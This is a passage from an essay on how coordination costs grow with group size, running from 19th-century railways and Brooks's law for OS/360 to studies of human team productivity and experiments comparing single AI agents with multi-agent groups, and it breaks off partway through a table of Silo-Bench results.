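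Rules alone were not enough to coordinate trains on the Eastern Railroad of Massachusetts when traffic grew. According to US Deadly Events' *Trains Collide, Eastern RR of Mass., Revere Station*, the railway's managers had never relied on the telegraph to direct trains. In August 1871 traffic rose to 192 trains a day, more than the timetable provided for. When an engine broke down, conductors and station-masters followed the general rules and waited, without help from headquarters. On 26 August two trains collided at Revere, near Boston, and at least 29 people died. The rules had presumably worked while traffic stayed close to the timetable, which fits Galbraith's point that a plan made in advance needs little communication until surprises become frequent.

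The railways all needed some way to coordinate trains, but for decades they used several different ones. Chandler records that the Baltimore and Ohio reorganised before the Erie, in 1847, while planning to build across the mountains, and that the Pennsylvania Railroad adopted its version in 1857. Divisions became general practice only by the end of the 1870s, almost forty years after the Western's collision. The Michigan Central seems to have begun with a structure based on departments, and on some other lines the chief engineer took charge of both the track and the engines.

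### OS/360 and Brooks's law

OS/360 was the operating system for IBM's System/360 family of computers, developed in the 1960s. Frederick Brooks managed its development in 1964 and 1965. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book about the experience, Brooks (1975) estimated that the system took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on it, including writers, machine operators, clerks and secretaries. It was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform well until several releases after the first. Brooks blamed most of the flaws on the design work done under his own management, but he also pointed out that OS/360 became reliable and widely used.

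The book's best-known sentence is "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks gives three reasons:

- Some work is indivisible. Much debugging has to happen in sequence, because one fault can hide the next, and more people do not shorten the sequence.
- Newcomers need training in the technology, the goals and the plan. Experienced staff have to provide it, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of newcomers.
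- People whose parts depend on one another have to communicate, and this effort can grow with the number of pairs.

Brooks illustrates the law with a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, with two months to do them in, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on working. At the end of that month there are five trained people and seven person-months of work left, plus the extra work of dividing the job again among five people and testing the product for longer. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

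Brooks's figures do not quite support this. Without the newcomers, the original three would finish at the end of the fifth month. With them, seven person-months of work would take the five people 1.4 months, so they would finish before the middle of the fifth month. The two dates would match only if the redivision and extra testing took another three person-months, a quarter of the original estimate, and Brooks gives no figure for them. The extra people do increase the total effort, from 15 person-months to at least 18.

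Later work supports this weaker version. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick modelled a medium-sized project in detail in *Software Project Dynamics* (1991) and concluded that adding people to a late project always raises its cost but does not always delay it further. Adding them early is much safer, because newcomers slow a project down at first and take weeks to make up for it. Richard Stutzke tested a simpler model against a real project that had slipped halfway through. Its managers doubled the staff and still met the original date.

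Stutzke left the extra communication in a larger team out of the model, judging it a second-order effect. If that is right, late additions may hurt a human team mainly because newcomers need training, and the growing number of pairs of people who must communicate may matter much less than its fame suggests. Neither model includes the work of redividing the job, although Brooks's own example depends heavily on it. Brooks read both studies and still defended the law as a rule of thumb for managers who are tempted to add people without thinking. It is fine for that purpose, but too crude to predict what a particular group will do.

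Brooks always made an exception for tasks that can be fully divided, such as reaping wheat or picking cotton, where people and months are interchangeable. The largest number of people a project can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has.

Some of the extra work that dependence creates does not come from headcount. Brooks estimated that a program costs at least three times as much when it has to work as a component of a larger system. The programmer has to follow exact definitions of its inputs and outputs, stay within a fixed share of memory and computer time, and test it in combination with the other components. One person writing every component alone would still have to do much of this. Brooks's rule for schedules allots a third of the time to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing, so programmers who wrote code instantly would shorten the schedule by only a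 sixth if nothing else changed.

Brooks explains that a small team would have been too slow to build OS/360, despite the problems of large teams. Even if people and months had been interchangeable, 200 people would have needed 25 years to do 5,000 person-years of work. He then supposes a team of ten, each seven times as productive as an average programmer, and assumes another sevenfold gain because the team needs less communication. That team would still take about ten years, by which time the product might be obsolete.

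Brooks's preferred compromise came from Harlan Mills, who proposed teams organised like surgical teams. One chief programmer designs, writes and tests the program. A less experienced copilot discusses the design and can take over in an emergency. The other eight members support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a builder of tools, a tester and an expert on the programming language. Twenty such teams would have 200 members, but only the 20 chief programmers would have to agree on the design. That leaves 190 pairs of people who have to agree, instead of 19,900. Mills's plan is a kind of hierarchy, though its main purpose is to reduce the number of people who have to agree.

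Barry Boehm studied 63 software projects, most of them in aerospace, and found that the cheapest schedule, in months, is about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months. Hardly any project succeeded in less than three-quarters of that time, however many people worked on it. By the cube-root rule, a job that needs eight times as much effort should take twice as long with four times the staff.

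The formula gives a schedule of about eight years for the 60,000 person-months of OS/360, with a practical minimum of about six. IBM took about four. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the total includes support staff and probably work on later releases, and the early releases were poor. Still, a rule fitted to 63 projects missed badly on an exceptionally large one. Rules fitted to small groups of AI agents may also miss badly when researchers extend them to thousands.

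### What grew in each case

| | Western Railroad, 1841 | New York and Erie, 1855 | OS/360, 1963–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | probably a few hundred | more than 4,000 | more than 1,000 at the peak |
| Distance | about 150 miles | nearly 500 miles | a minor problem |
| Main dependency | trains sharing one track | trains sharing one track, across five divisions | software components that had to work together |
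| Time to react | minutes | minutes to avoid a collision, hours to deal with a delay | weeks or months |

Headcount is a poor guide to how hard these organisations were to coordinate. The Western had the fewest people but still got into trouble, because its trains left so little time to correct a mistake. The Erie had about four times as many people as OS/360, but McCallum could leave most daily decisions to five superintendents because much of the work was already divided by geography. A late train disturbs nearby trains first and affects a distant division only through a chain of further delays, so the railway was nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

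OS/360 had no geography to divide it by, so its programmers had to create the boundaries between components themselves. Brooks describes faults that appeared only when components were combined, and the number of combinations to test grew much faster than the number of components. In the early 1970s the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that each module should keep its data private and let other modules use it only through a fixed set of operations, so that other programmers would not need to know how it worked inside. Brooks at first rejected this idea because he thought everyone on a project should see everything, but twenty years later he conceded that Parnas had been right. Well-chosen boundaries can therefore replace some of the communication between programmers.

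Agents that build one program together have dependencies like those of OS/360, and the code may change within minutes. This combination makes their position harder than McCallum's or Brooks's. McCallum also had little time, but his railway had convenient boundaries. Brooks had months to notice a problem in OS/360, which lacked such boundaries.

### How far the cases support the argument

Writers return to the Erie Railroad and OS/360 because something went visibly wrong and an articulate manager described it. There is less to write about organisations that grew without much trouble, and fewer records of those that collapsed early. Two or three such cases can show that a problem is real, but not how often large organisations have it or whether a particular structure solves it.

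The Erie's later history does not prove that its structure worked either. The railway went into receivership in 1859, four years after McCallum's chart, though its debts may have had little to do with how it ran its trains. According to popular accounts, other big railways copied its system and then ran as effectively as small ones, but their organisation charts may not explain much of their later prosperity.

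Critics also dispute that large companies hired so many managers in order to coordinate work. Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin credit Chandler's *The Visible Hand* with a compelling alternative to the older view that robber barons created big business. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought Chandler had overcorrected, and argued in a 1981 critique that big firms grew largely because size gave their owners power over workers, competitors and markets, and that talk of efficiency hid this. If Perrow was right, the number of managers in a large company is weak evidence of how much coordination its work requires, and no evidence of what AI agents need.

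Chandler replied that power cannot explain where the large firms appeared. Managerial hierarchies lasted in industries where technology and markets rewarded a fast, steady flow of goods, but not in many others, although owners everywhere would have liked more power. This is a good answer to the claim that power explains everything, but power could still explain some of the layers and reports within the firms that lasted. The Western's reorganisation is hard to explain by power alone, since it followed a fatal collision and dealt directly with the cause. The Erie's monthly comparisons of routes are more ambiguous, because a board can use the same figures to coordinate divisions and to control the people who run them.

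Even where managers solved a coordination problem, the solution may have suited only the technology of the time. Langlois (2003) argues in *The vanishing hand* that managers took over when production became too fast for the markets and communications of the day to coordinate, and lost ground once both had caught up. McCallum's divisions fit this account, since he delegated decisions partly because headquarters could not receive news and send back orders in time.

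Better tools have also removed some of the jobs in Mills's programming team. The clerk logged every run of the program, filed the printed results and kept track of each version, and the secretaries typed the correspondence. Software now does nearly all of the clerk's work and most of the typing. The reason for having a chief programmer remains, because programmers still disagree about designs and still need someone to test whether the parts work together.

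## Measurements of how human teams perform as they grow

Researchers have measured how output per person changes as groups grow, in studies of people pulling ropes, writing software and mapping storm damage. Some found that people produce less in larger groups, and others found that they produce more. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted.

### Pulling on a rope

In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard workers could push or pull a load. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, traced his original report, published in 1913, and found that comparing groups with individuals was only a secondary interest. Most psychologists learned his famous figures from a short summary from 1927. Compared with pulling alone, each person pulled 93% as hard in pairs, 85% in threes and 49% in groups of eight, so eight people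 together pulled about as hard as four pulling separately.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner called this kind of shortfall process loss, meaning the gap between what a group could produce, given its task and its members' abilities, and what it actually produces. Members may coordinate badly, for example by pulling at different moments, or they may lose motivation and pull less hard. Both Ringelmann and Steiner mainly blamed coordination. The distinction matters for AI agents because only people might slack, but poor coordination would weaken any team.

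In *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974), Ingham, Levinger and colleagues separated the two causes. They built a wooden frame with six pulling positions and a gauge that recorded the strain on the rope. In their first experiment, 102 male students pulled alone and in groups of two to six. The average pull per person fell to 91% of the solo level in pairs and 82% in threes, but only to 78% in sixes. The differences between groups of three and larger groups could have been due to chance.

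In the second experiment, 36 blindfolded students each pulled at the front of the rope, believing that up to five others were pulling behind them. The others were the researchers' helpers, who made the rope sway and sounded as if they were straining but did not pull. Only one person was pulling, so poor coordination could not have reduced the force. The average pull still fell to 85% of its solo level when students thought they were in a group of three, and to 86% for a supposed group of six.

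Most of the loss in these small groups therefore seems to have come from motivation. Subtracting one experiment's losses from the other's leaves about 3 percentage points of coordination loss in groups of three and 8 in groups of six. Coordination loss may keep growing after the loss of effort has levelled off, but the procedures differed slightly and the subtraction is too crude to confirm this. Human motives may not explain all of the loss, since Ingham and colleagues mention an observation that ants in groups of three or four pulled their prey with only 77% as much force per ant as single ants did.

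In Ringelmann's figures, the pull per person falls by about 7 percentage points for each person added. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, because a group of sixteen would then be unable to pull at all. Ingham's groups of six pulled 4.7 times as hard as one person, and by that size their losses had nearly stopped growing.

### Output in open-source software

Pulling a rope is unusual because a group's potential is the sum of its members' individual pulls. Nobody knows the potential output of a software team, but researchers can compare a project's output at different team sizes because public projects keep a dated record of every commit, a batch of changes that a developer adds to the shared code.

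*How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. The researchers divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of commits with the number of people who made them. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers to the power of 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits.

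Sornette and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that work prompts more work, as when a new feature contains a bug that somebody else fixes. The other does not involve cooperation. A few contributors make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Suppose the chance that someone makes more than *r* commits is proportional to 1/*r*<sup>0.75</sup>. The most productive of 100 contributors will then typically make about 22 times as many commits as the most productive of ten, and the group's total will grow by about the same factor. Sornette and colleagues did not try to determine which explanation was right. The cause may also run the other way, with busy periods attracting more developers.

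Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. They studied 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 contributors, and measured output by the number of characters changed. They counted anyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days as a team member, because someone inactive for longer has less than a 10% chance of returning.

*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) compares the two sets of results. In Scholtes's data, output per team member fell as team size to the power of −0.86, so doubling the team cut output per member by 45% and raised total output by only 10%. If the same output is divided by the number of developers active that week instead of by the whole team, the exponent is −0.36, and a doubling cuts output per active developer by 22%. About half of the apparent loss therefore depends on whether the team includes inactive developers,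 such as someone who changed one line nine months ago.

Maillart and Sornette thought the choice of projects explained much of the disagreement. Most projects in the 2014 study were small, and its exponent dropped to about 1 or less once more than 30 to 50 developers were active. They also argued that averages are misleading when a few people do most of the work.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested the first of these arguments by applying each research group's method to the other group's projects. They also found a likely bias in each method. Sornette's group had apparently kept only the periods in which the relationship between output and team size differed clearly from zero, which removed many of the weakest results. Scholtes's group had included each project's first days, when one or two people often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes very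 small teams seem highly productive. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than team size.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, keeping all periods | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The findings depend more on the choice of method than on the choice of projects. Even after both corrections, the two methods produce different results for many of the same projects, so neither original result is a safe basis for predicting how a larger team will perform.

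*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence, although Scholtes co-wrote it too. The researchers sampled 201 projects from ten size bands, so that small projects would not dominate, and measured output in eight ways, from commits to code complexity. When team size was the only explanatory variable, their estimates imply that doubling a team cuts output per member by 13% to 21%, so total output still rises by more than half. When they also controlled for patterns of collaboration, the cut was 22% to 30%.

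Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in productivity. This rose to nearly half on most measures when the analysis also included how many colleagues' code each developer edited and what share of the edits were to other people's code. Productivity was lower where that share was larger. It was higher where developers edited the code of many colleagues, though this may only mean that busy developers touch more of the program.

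Two large projects in Scholtes's sample differ in this way. Specs is a collection of description files for more than 7,000 software libraries, and a small separate group looks after each library. Zend Framework 2 is a single integrated program for building websites. The fitted exponents imply that doubling the team would cut output per member by about 8% in Specs and 73% in Zend, where total output would fall by almost half. These were the extremes among eleven large projects, and Zend's strict testing rules may have lowered its output while improving quality. But the contrast is what we would expect from Thompson's distinction between pooled and reciprocal work.

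How a team divides its work may matter too. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally. That arrangement resembles the surgical team that Brooks recommended.

### Mapping a typhoon

In records of past projects, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between large and small teams. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, assigned people to teams at random. They formed 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 online workers and gave each team an hour to map damage from a 2012 typhoon in the Philippines. The workers had to find relevant reports among 1,567 Twitter messages, classify the damage, locate it on a map and check one another's entries.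 They could talk in chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise themselves. Each worker's pay depended on the team's result and the worker's own active time.

The researchers scored each team on how many of 49 verified events it found and how many of its reports were correct. Larger teams scored higher. The gains seemed to shrink as teams grew, but that could be due to chance. Many workers in the larger teams complained afterwards that there were too many people to coordinate and that smaller teams would have done better. They were wrong about the scores, because people notice the effort of coordinating but cannot see how their team would have done without it.

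Workers in the largest teams each put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also moved towards easier work, spending about half as much time classifying events and more time discarding irrelevant messages. But more people worked on each event, so they could correct one another's mistakes.

To weigh these effects, Mao and colleagues created artificial teams by pooling the reports of up to 18 people who had worked alone. Small real teams generally did worse than artificial ones of similar size. But the artificial teams' scores peaked at about eight hours of combined work and then declined, because pooling more reports added errors faster than newly found events. Real teams of 16 or more people scored 0.54 out of 1 on average, while artificial teams of that size scored 0.35.

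The comparison somewhat favours the real teams. Only eight of them were large, and half of those had places for 32 people, while no artificial team had more than 18. Nobody edited the artificial teams' pooled reports either, and removing duplicates and obvious errors might have given those teams much of the same benefit with far less discussion. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a group can gain from collaboration even when effort per person falls, so such a fall does not prove that people would do better working separately.

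### The share of administrators

In a 1970 study of American state employment agencies and their local offices, the sociologist Peter Blau found that larger organisations had a smaller share of administrative staff, though the share fell more and more slowly as size increased. If coordination became steadily harder with size, large organisations might instead need a growing share of managers and clerks.

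Blau described two opposing effects of size on the need for managers. In a larger organisation each manager can supervise more people, which reduces the share of managers it needs. But a larger organisation also splits into more departments, levels and offices, and needs more managers to coordinate them. The first effect was larger, so Blau's finding is more favourable to large organisations than the earlier arithmetic on hierarchies, which assumed a fixed span of control.

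The administrative share is weak evidence that coordination gets easier with size. The work of local employment offices is largely pooled, so standard rules can cover most of it. The share also omits the time everyone else spends in meetings or waiting for a decision, so an organisation could employ few administrators and still spend much of its working day on coordination.

### Groups of 150

The best-known threshold for human group size is 150, which comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. Primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. Dunbar reasoned that brain size limits group size because each animal has to keep track of its relationships with the others. In the early 1990s he fitted a line to data on other primates and extended it to the human brain, which gave a group size of about 148. The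 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 100 to 230, too wide to support a rule about exactly 150 people.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated Dunbar's calculation with more data and with methods that account for how species are related. The model closest to Dunbar's hypothesis gave an average human group size of 69, with a 95% interval from 4 to 292. Their other main models gave averages between 16 and 109, and one interval reached 520. They also pointed out that a fitted line like this estimates the average group size, not the maximum. By then the Swedish Tax Authority had restructured its offices to stay below 150 people because of Dunbar's number.

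Lindenfors and colleagues are right that nobody can derive a useful number from primate brains in this way. They also conclude that there is no hard cognitive limit on human sociality, but that needs other evidence, because an interval that wide is compatible with a limit of almost any size. The other evidence they offer is that food and predators may determine the size of primate groups more than brains do, and that people have institutions that help them deal with large numbers of others.

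Defenders of the number also have evidence that does not depend on brains. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) collects estimates of how many people an individual keeps in touch with, from sources such as Christmas card lists, wedding invitations and phone records. The estimates average about 154 but range from 78 to 250, and the sources count different kinds of relationship. Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani (2011), in *Modeling Users' Activity on Twitter Networks*, analysed the conversations of 1.7 million people and concluded that a user can maintain at most 100 to 200 stable relationships.

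The apparent limit on how many relationships Twitter users maintain depends on how it is measured. *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies* (2015) repeated the analysis on another sample and found that replies per friend peaked at about 87 friends, close to the original figure of about 80. But the number of friends whom users mentioned by name stopped growing at 71, compared with 35 to 40 in earlier work. People plainly cannot maintain an unlimited number of relationships, but the evidence does not single out 150 as the limit.

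Even if there were an exact limit on how many relationships a person can maintain, organisations could grow beyond it. In a company of 10,000, each employee could know 150 colleagues, and the company could rely on job titles, rules and written records where people don't know each other. But the head of a large organisation can't know everyone personally, the way the superintendent of McCallum's fifty-mile railway could. Researchers have since looked for a comparable limit on how many AI agents can reach agreement, in groups of up to 1,000.

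### One threshold or several

Several group sizes between 3 and 150 could be called turning points, but they concern different things, and none is a size at which a group stops functioning. In Ingham's experiments, the loss of effort levelled off at three people. In the typhoon experiment, pooling independent reports stopped helping at about eight hours of combined work. The advantage that Sornette's team found in open-source projects disappeared somewhere between 30 and 50 active developers. The figure of 150 refers to how many people one person can know.

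Gote and colleagues looked directly for a best team size. Output per member peaked on two of their eight measures, at 7 people on one and 19 on the other. They warned against taking either number seriously, and found no good evidence of a peak after accounting for patterns of collaboration. The data fit a gradual decline in output per member better than a threshold.

Gunther's law predicts that total output falls beyond a certain size, which is worse than a gradual decline. Apart from Zend, the measurements show little sign of this. This is less reassuring than it seems, because volunteers can leave a project when they start getting in one another's way, and projects that became unmanageable are less likely to appear in a sample of popular ones. An employer, or someone running a fixed number of AI agents, can keep a group above its best size for much longer.

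## Experiments comparing one AI agent with several

Researchers can give the same task to one copy of an AI model and to a group of copies, and repeat the test as often as they can afford. Studies of human teams always compare different people, because a person can't be copied. Experiments with AI agents therefore avoid much of the doubt that affects the open-source studies. The main remaining problem is that a group usually does more computation than a single agent, so a higher score may only show that more computation helps.

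### The token budget

In Anthropic's research system of 2025, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 divided each research question among agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and combined their findings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in internal tests. The programmer Simon Willison, who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems, found Anthropic's account convincing (Willison, 2025).

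The group also used far more tokens. The blog post *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work* repeats Anthropic's estimate that an ordinary agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system 15 times as many. By those figures, the group used 3.75 times the single agent's tokens to get 1.9 times its score. This comparison is only a guide, because the token figures are general averages, not measurements from this test. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, so much of the group's advantage may have come from the extra tokens.

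Extra computation can raise a score without any cooperation. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks, its attempts are independent, and someone can recognise a correct answer. Four attempts will then solve 87% of the tasks. A researcher who compared four cooperating agents with a single attempt might credit cooperation with a gain that repetition could have produced. A budget-matched comparison avoids this by giving the single agent and the group the same total computation.

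A comparison between one agent and a group can be fair without giving them equal token budgets. A single agent's context window fills up, while each member of a group starts with an empty one, so a group may make good use of a budget that one agent would waste. Users in a hurry may also care more about elapsed time than token use, and agents working in parallel can finish sooner even when they use more tokens.

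Counting tokens is also not enough for a fair comparison if the single agents and the group do different work. In its search for security flaws, Anthropic compared 45 agents that shared a forum with separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the communicating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The communicating agents therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. However, roughly half of their flaws were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Inside those directories, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate per token. The freedom to choose where to look may have helped more than the discussion.

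### One agent against four kinds of group

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the most thorough attempt so far at a fair comparison. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested five arrangements:

- A single agent does everything.
- In an independent group, three agents work separately. The system joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
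- In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks their results over several rounds.
- In a decentralised group, three agents debate with one another over three rounds and try to agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between the other agents.

All five arrangements had the same tools and instructions, and the researchers aimed to give them equal computation. The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4 and 3.7. The newest, Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so all nine are now more than a year old.

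The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule), making 180 configurations. The researchers later added two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Anthropic had withdrawn Sonnet 3.7 by then, so they tested only the other eight models on these, which added 80 configurations and brought the total to 260.

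The table gives the single agents' average score on each benchmark, and the relative difference between that average and the best and worst reported group scores.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best group | Lowest reported group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | answering questions set for a junior analyst | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across many web pages | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
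| Workbench | office work with email, calendars and similar tools | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | system administration by typed commands | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported bugs in real software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | making items in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

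The average change across all benchmarks and group types was −0.3%, but this average combines very large gains and losses. The results for the two added benchmarks are the least certain because each configuration attempted only 20 of their tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on each score.

Finance Agent and PlanCraft differ in how easily their tasks divide. Answering a question about a merger involves researching the news, the companies' official filings and the likely effect on operations. Three agents can do this research at the same time, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. The centralised group split this task into three jobs, but only the crafting was necessary. It assigned the recipe to one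 agent, the crafting to another, and gave a third the job of checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

The PlanCraft result is good evidence that dividing sequential work can be harmful, but part of the harm came from a design that divided every task, even those with no separable parts. An orchestrator free to give the whole job to one agent could have avoided much of the loss.

On Finance Agent, independent groups, whose members never exchanged a message, scored 57% higher than single agents, so more than two-thirds of the best group's gain was available without any coordination. Answers are marked against a list of points that experts expect, so three answers joined together may score higher simply because they cover more of the list.

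The budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial on average. But they allowed a single agent at most 10 steps, the debating agents a combined 27, and the three agents under an orchestrator a combined 45. They also report that single agents and centralised groups succeeded almost equally often, but that single agents had about three times as many successes per token. Together, these results imply that the centralised groups used about three times as many tokens. If the groups did use more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are more striking and their gains on Finance Agent less impressive.

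### How errors spread

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post on Google Research's website, reported that independent groups of agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid groups and 4.4 for groups with an orchestrator.

Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so the groups gave about 1.2 times as many wrong answers, not 17 times as many. The larger numbers come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' logs, and are supposed to show how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are hard to interpret for independent agents, which do not coordinate and among which Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures. The ratio also had no significant effect of its own on performance once the researchers accounted for other factors.

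Their counts of particular mistakes show more clearly what an orchestrator contributes. The rate of overlooking a fact that an agent had already established was 16% to 25% for single agents, 24% for independent groups, 11% for groups that debated and 8% for groups with an orchestrator. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over who should do what, was 2% with an orchestrator, 3% in debating groups and 12% in hybrid groups. Having another agent check the work seems to have caught some mistakes, while the more complicated hybrid arrangement introduced new ones.

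### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts how well a configuration will perform. It implies that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, because a better single agent leaves less room for improvement while the group still has to coordinate. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

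*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the enlarged study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). It has the same authors, the same 260 configurations and the same fitted results as the later version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The evidence for the formula weakened as the study grew:

| | First version, 180 configurations | Enlarged version, 260 configurations |
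|---|---|---|
| Share of variation predicted in held-out data (R²) | 0.513 | 0.373, or 0.413 with another measure of model ability |
| Strength of the saturation effect | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Best arrangement correctly chosen in held-out configurations | 87% | 87% |

The first column combines the abstract of the first version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with the post by Kim and Liu. The first version presented its findings as quantitative scaling principles, but the journal article describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". A version of the formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination hardly improved the predictions.

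The evidence for the threshold is weaker than it looks, even as a practical rule. Results from the same benchmark resemble one another, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide much less evidence than 260 independent results would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the saturation effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score remained significant. But that coefficient is positive and mainly reflects that groups do better on tasks that single agents also do well on, so it does not show that extra agents stop helping.

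The 45% threshold may also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In the fitted formula, the number of agents had almost no effect of its own, which puts the threshold near the average single-agent score of about 46%. Harder or easier benchmarks might have changed that average and moved the threshold with it. Workbench is a partial exception to the threshold, because decentralised groups did slightly better there than single agents, which scored 63%.

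The researchers also tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | Single agent | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The formula predicted that a hybrid group would be best for all three models, and it was wrong each time. Picking the best of four groups after seeing the results exaggerates the gains a little, but the two Gemini models still improved by about 40% in relative terms. All three models rank above every model in the main study on a general index of ability. This suggests that more capable models can still benefit from working in groups, at least on tasks where a single agent often fails. Kim and Liu had written in January 2026 that smarter models accelerate the need for multi-agent systems, provided the arrangement suits the task. The journal article's title suggests the opposite, but the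 two claims are compatible if a model stops benefiting from collaboration on one task after another while people keep giving it harder tasks.

Two studies of group size provide little evidence about large groups, such as one of 80 agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to data from groups of up to four agents, and found that the number of turns grows roughly as group size to the power 1.7. The curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, compared with about 7 for one. The researchers concluded that under a fixed budget, groups of more than three or four leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. But when they tested groups of one to nine agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven. Groups running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. In a separate test on building applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* found that token use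 per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications.

A test with a simulated Mars rover fits the pattern of several agents doing worse than one when a task gives little reason to divide it. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared one model that received the whole situation with separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The single model was much faster and used far fewer tokens. It was also slightly more accurate, though that difference could have been due to chance.

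### When each agent has part of the information

In the rover test, the single model had all the information it needed. Real groups often exist because nobody has all the information, or because there is too much of it for one context window. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation with groups of 2 to 100 agents. Each agent received an equal share of the data for a problem, and the agents had to communicate to find an answer that depended on all of it.

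The 30 problems were of three kinds, which roughly match pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence. In the simplest kind, such as finding the largest number in the data set, each agent can process its own share and pass on one result. In the second, such as calculating running totals, each agent mainly needs information from its neighbours. In the third, such as sorting all the numbers, any agent may need data from any other. The researchers tested each problem with every combination of three ways of communicating, six group sizes and three open-weight models from 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B), which made 1,620 experiments.

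DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average success rate (the share of agents that submitted the right answer) at 37%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 17% and Qwen3-Next at 8%. Liu and colleagues also gave single agents the complete data. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's success rates, first for the single agent and then for the group.

| Agents in the group | Combine separate results | Depend on neighbours | Depend on everyone |
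|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% / 82% | 90% / 62% | 80% / 41% |
| 10 | 77% / 51% | 73% / 22% | 60% / 9% |
| 50 | 33% / 18% | 30% / 6% | 27% / 0% |
| 100 | 20% / 10% | 13% / 5% | 10% / 0% |

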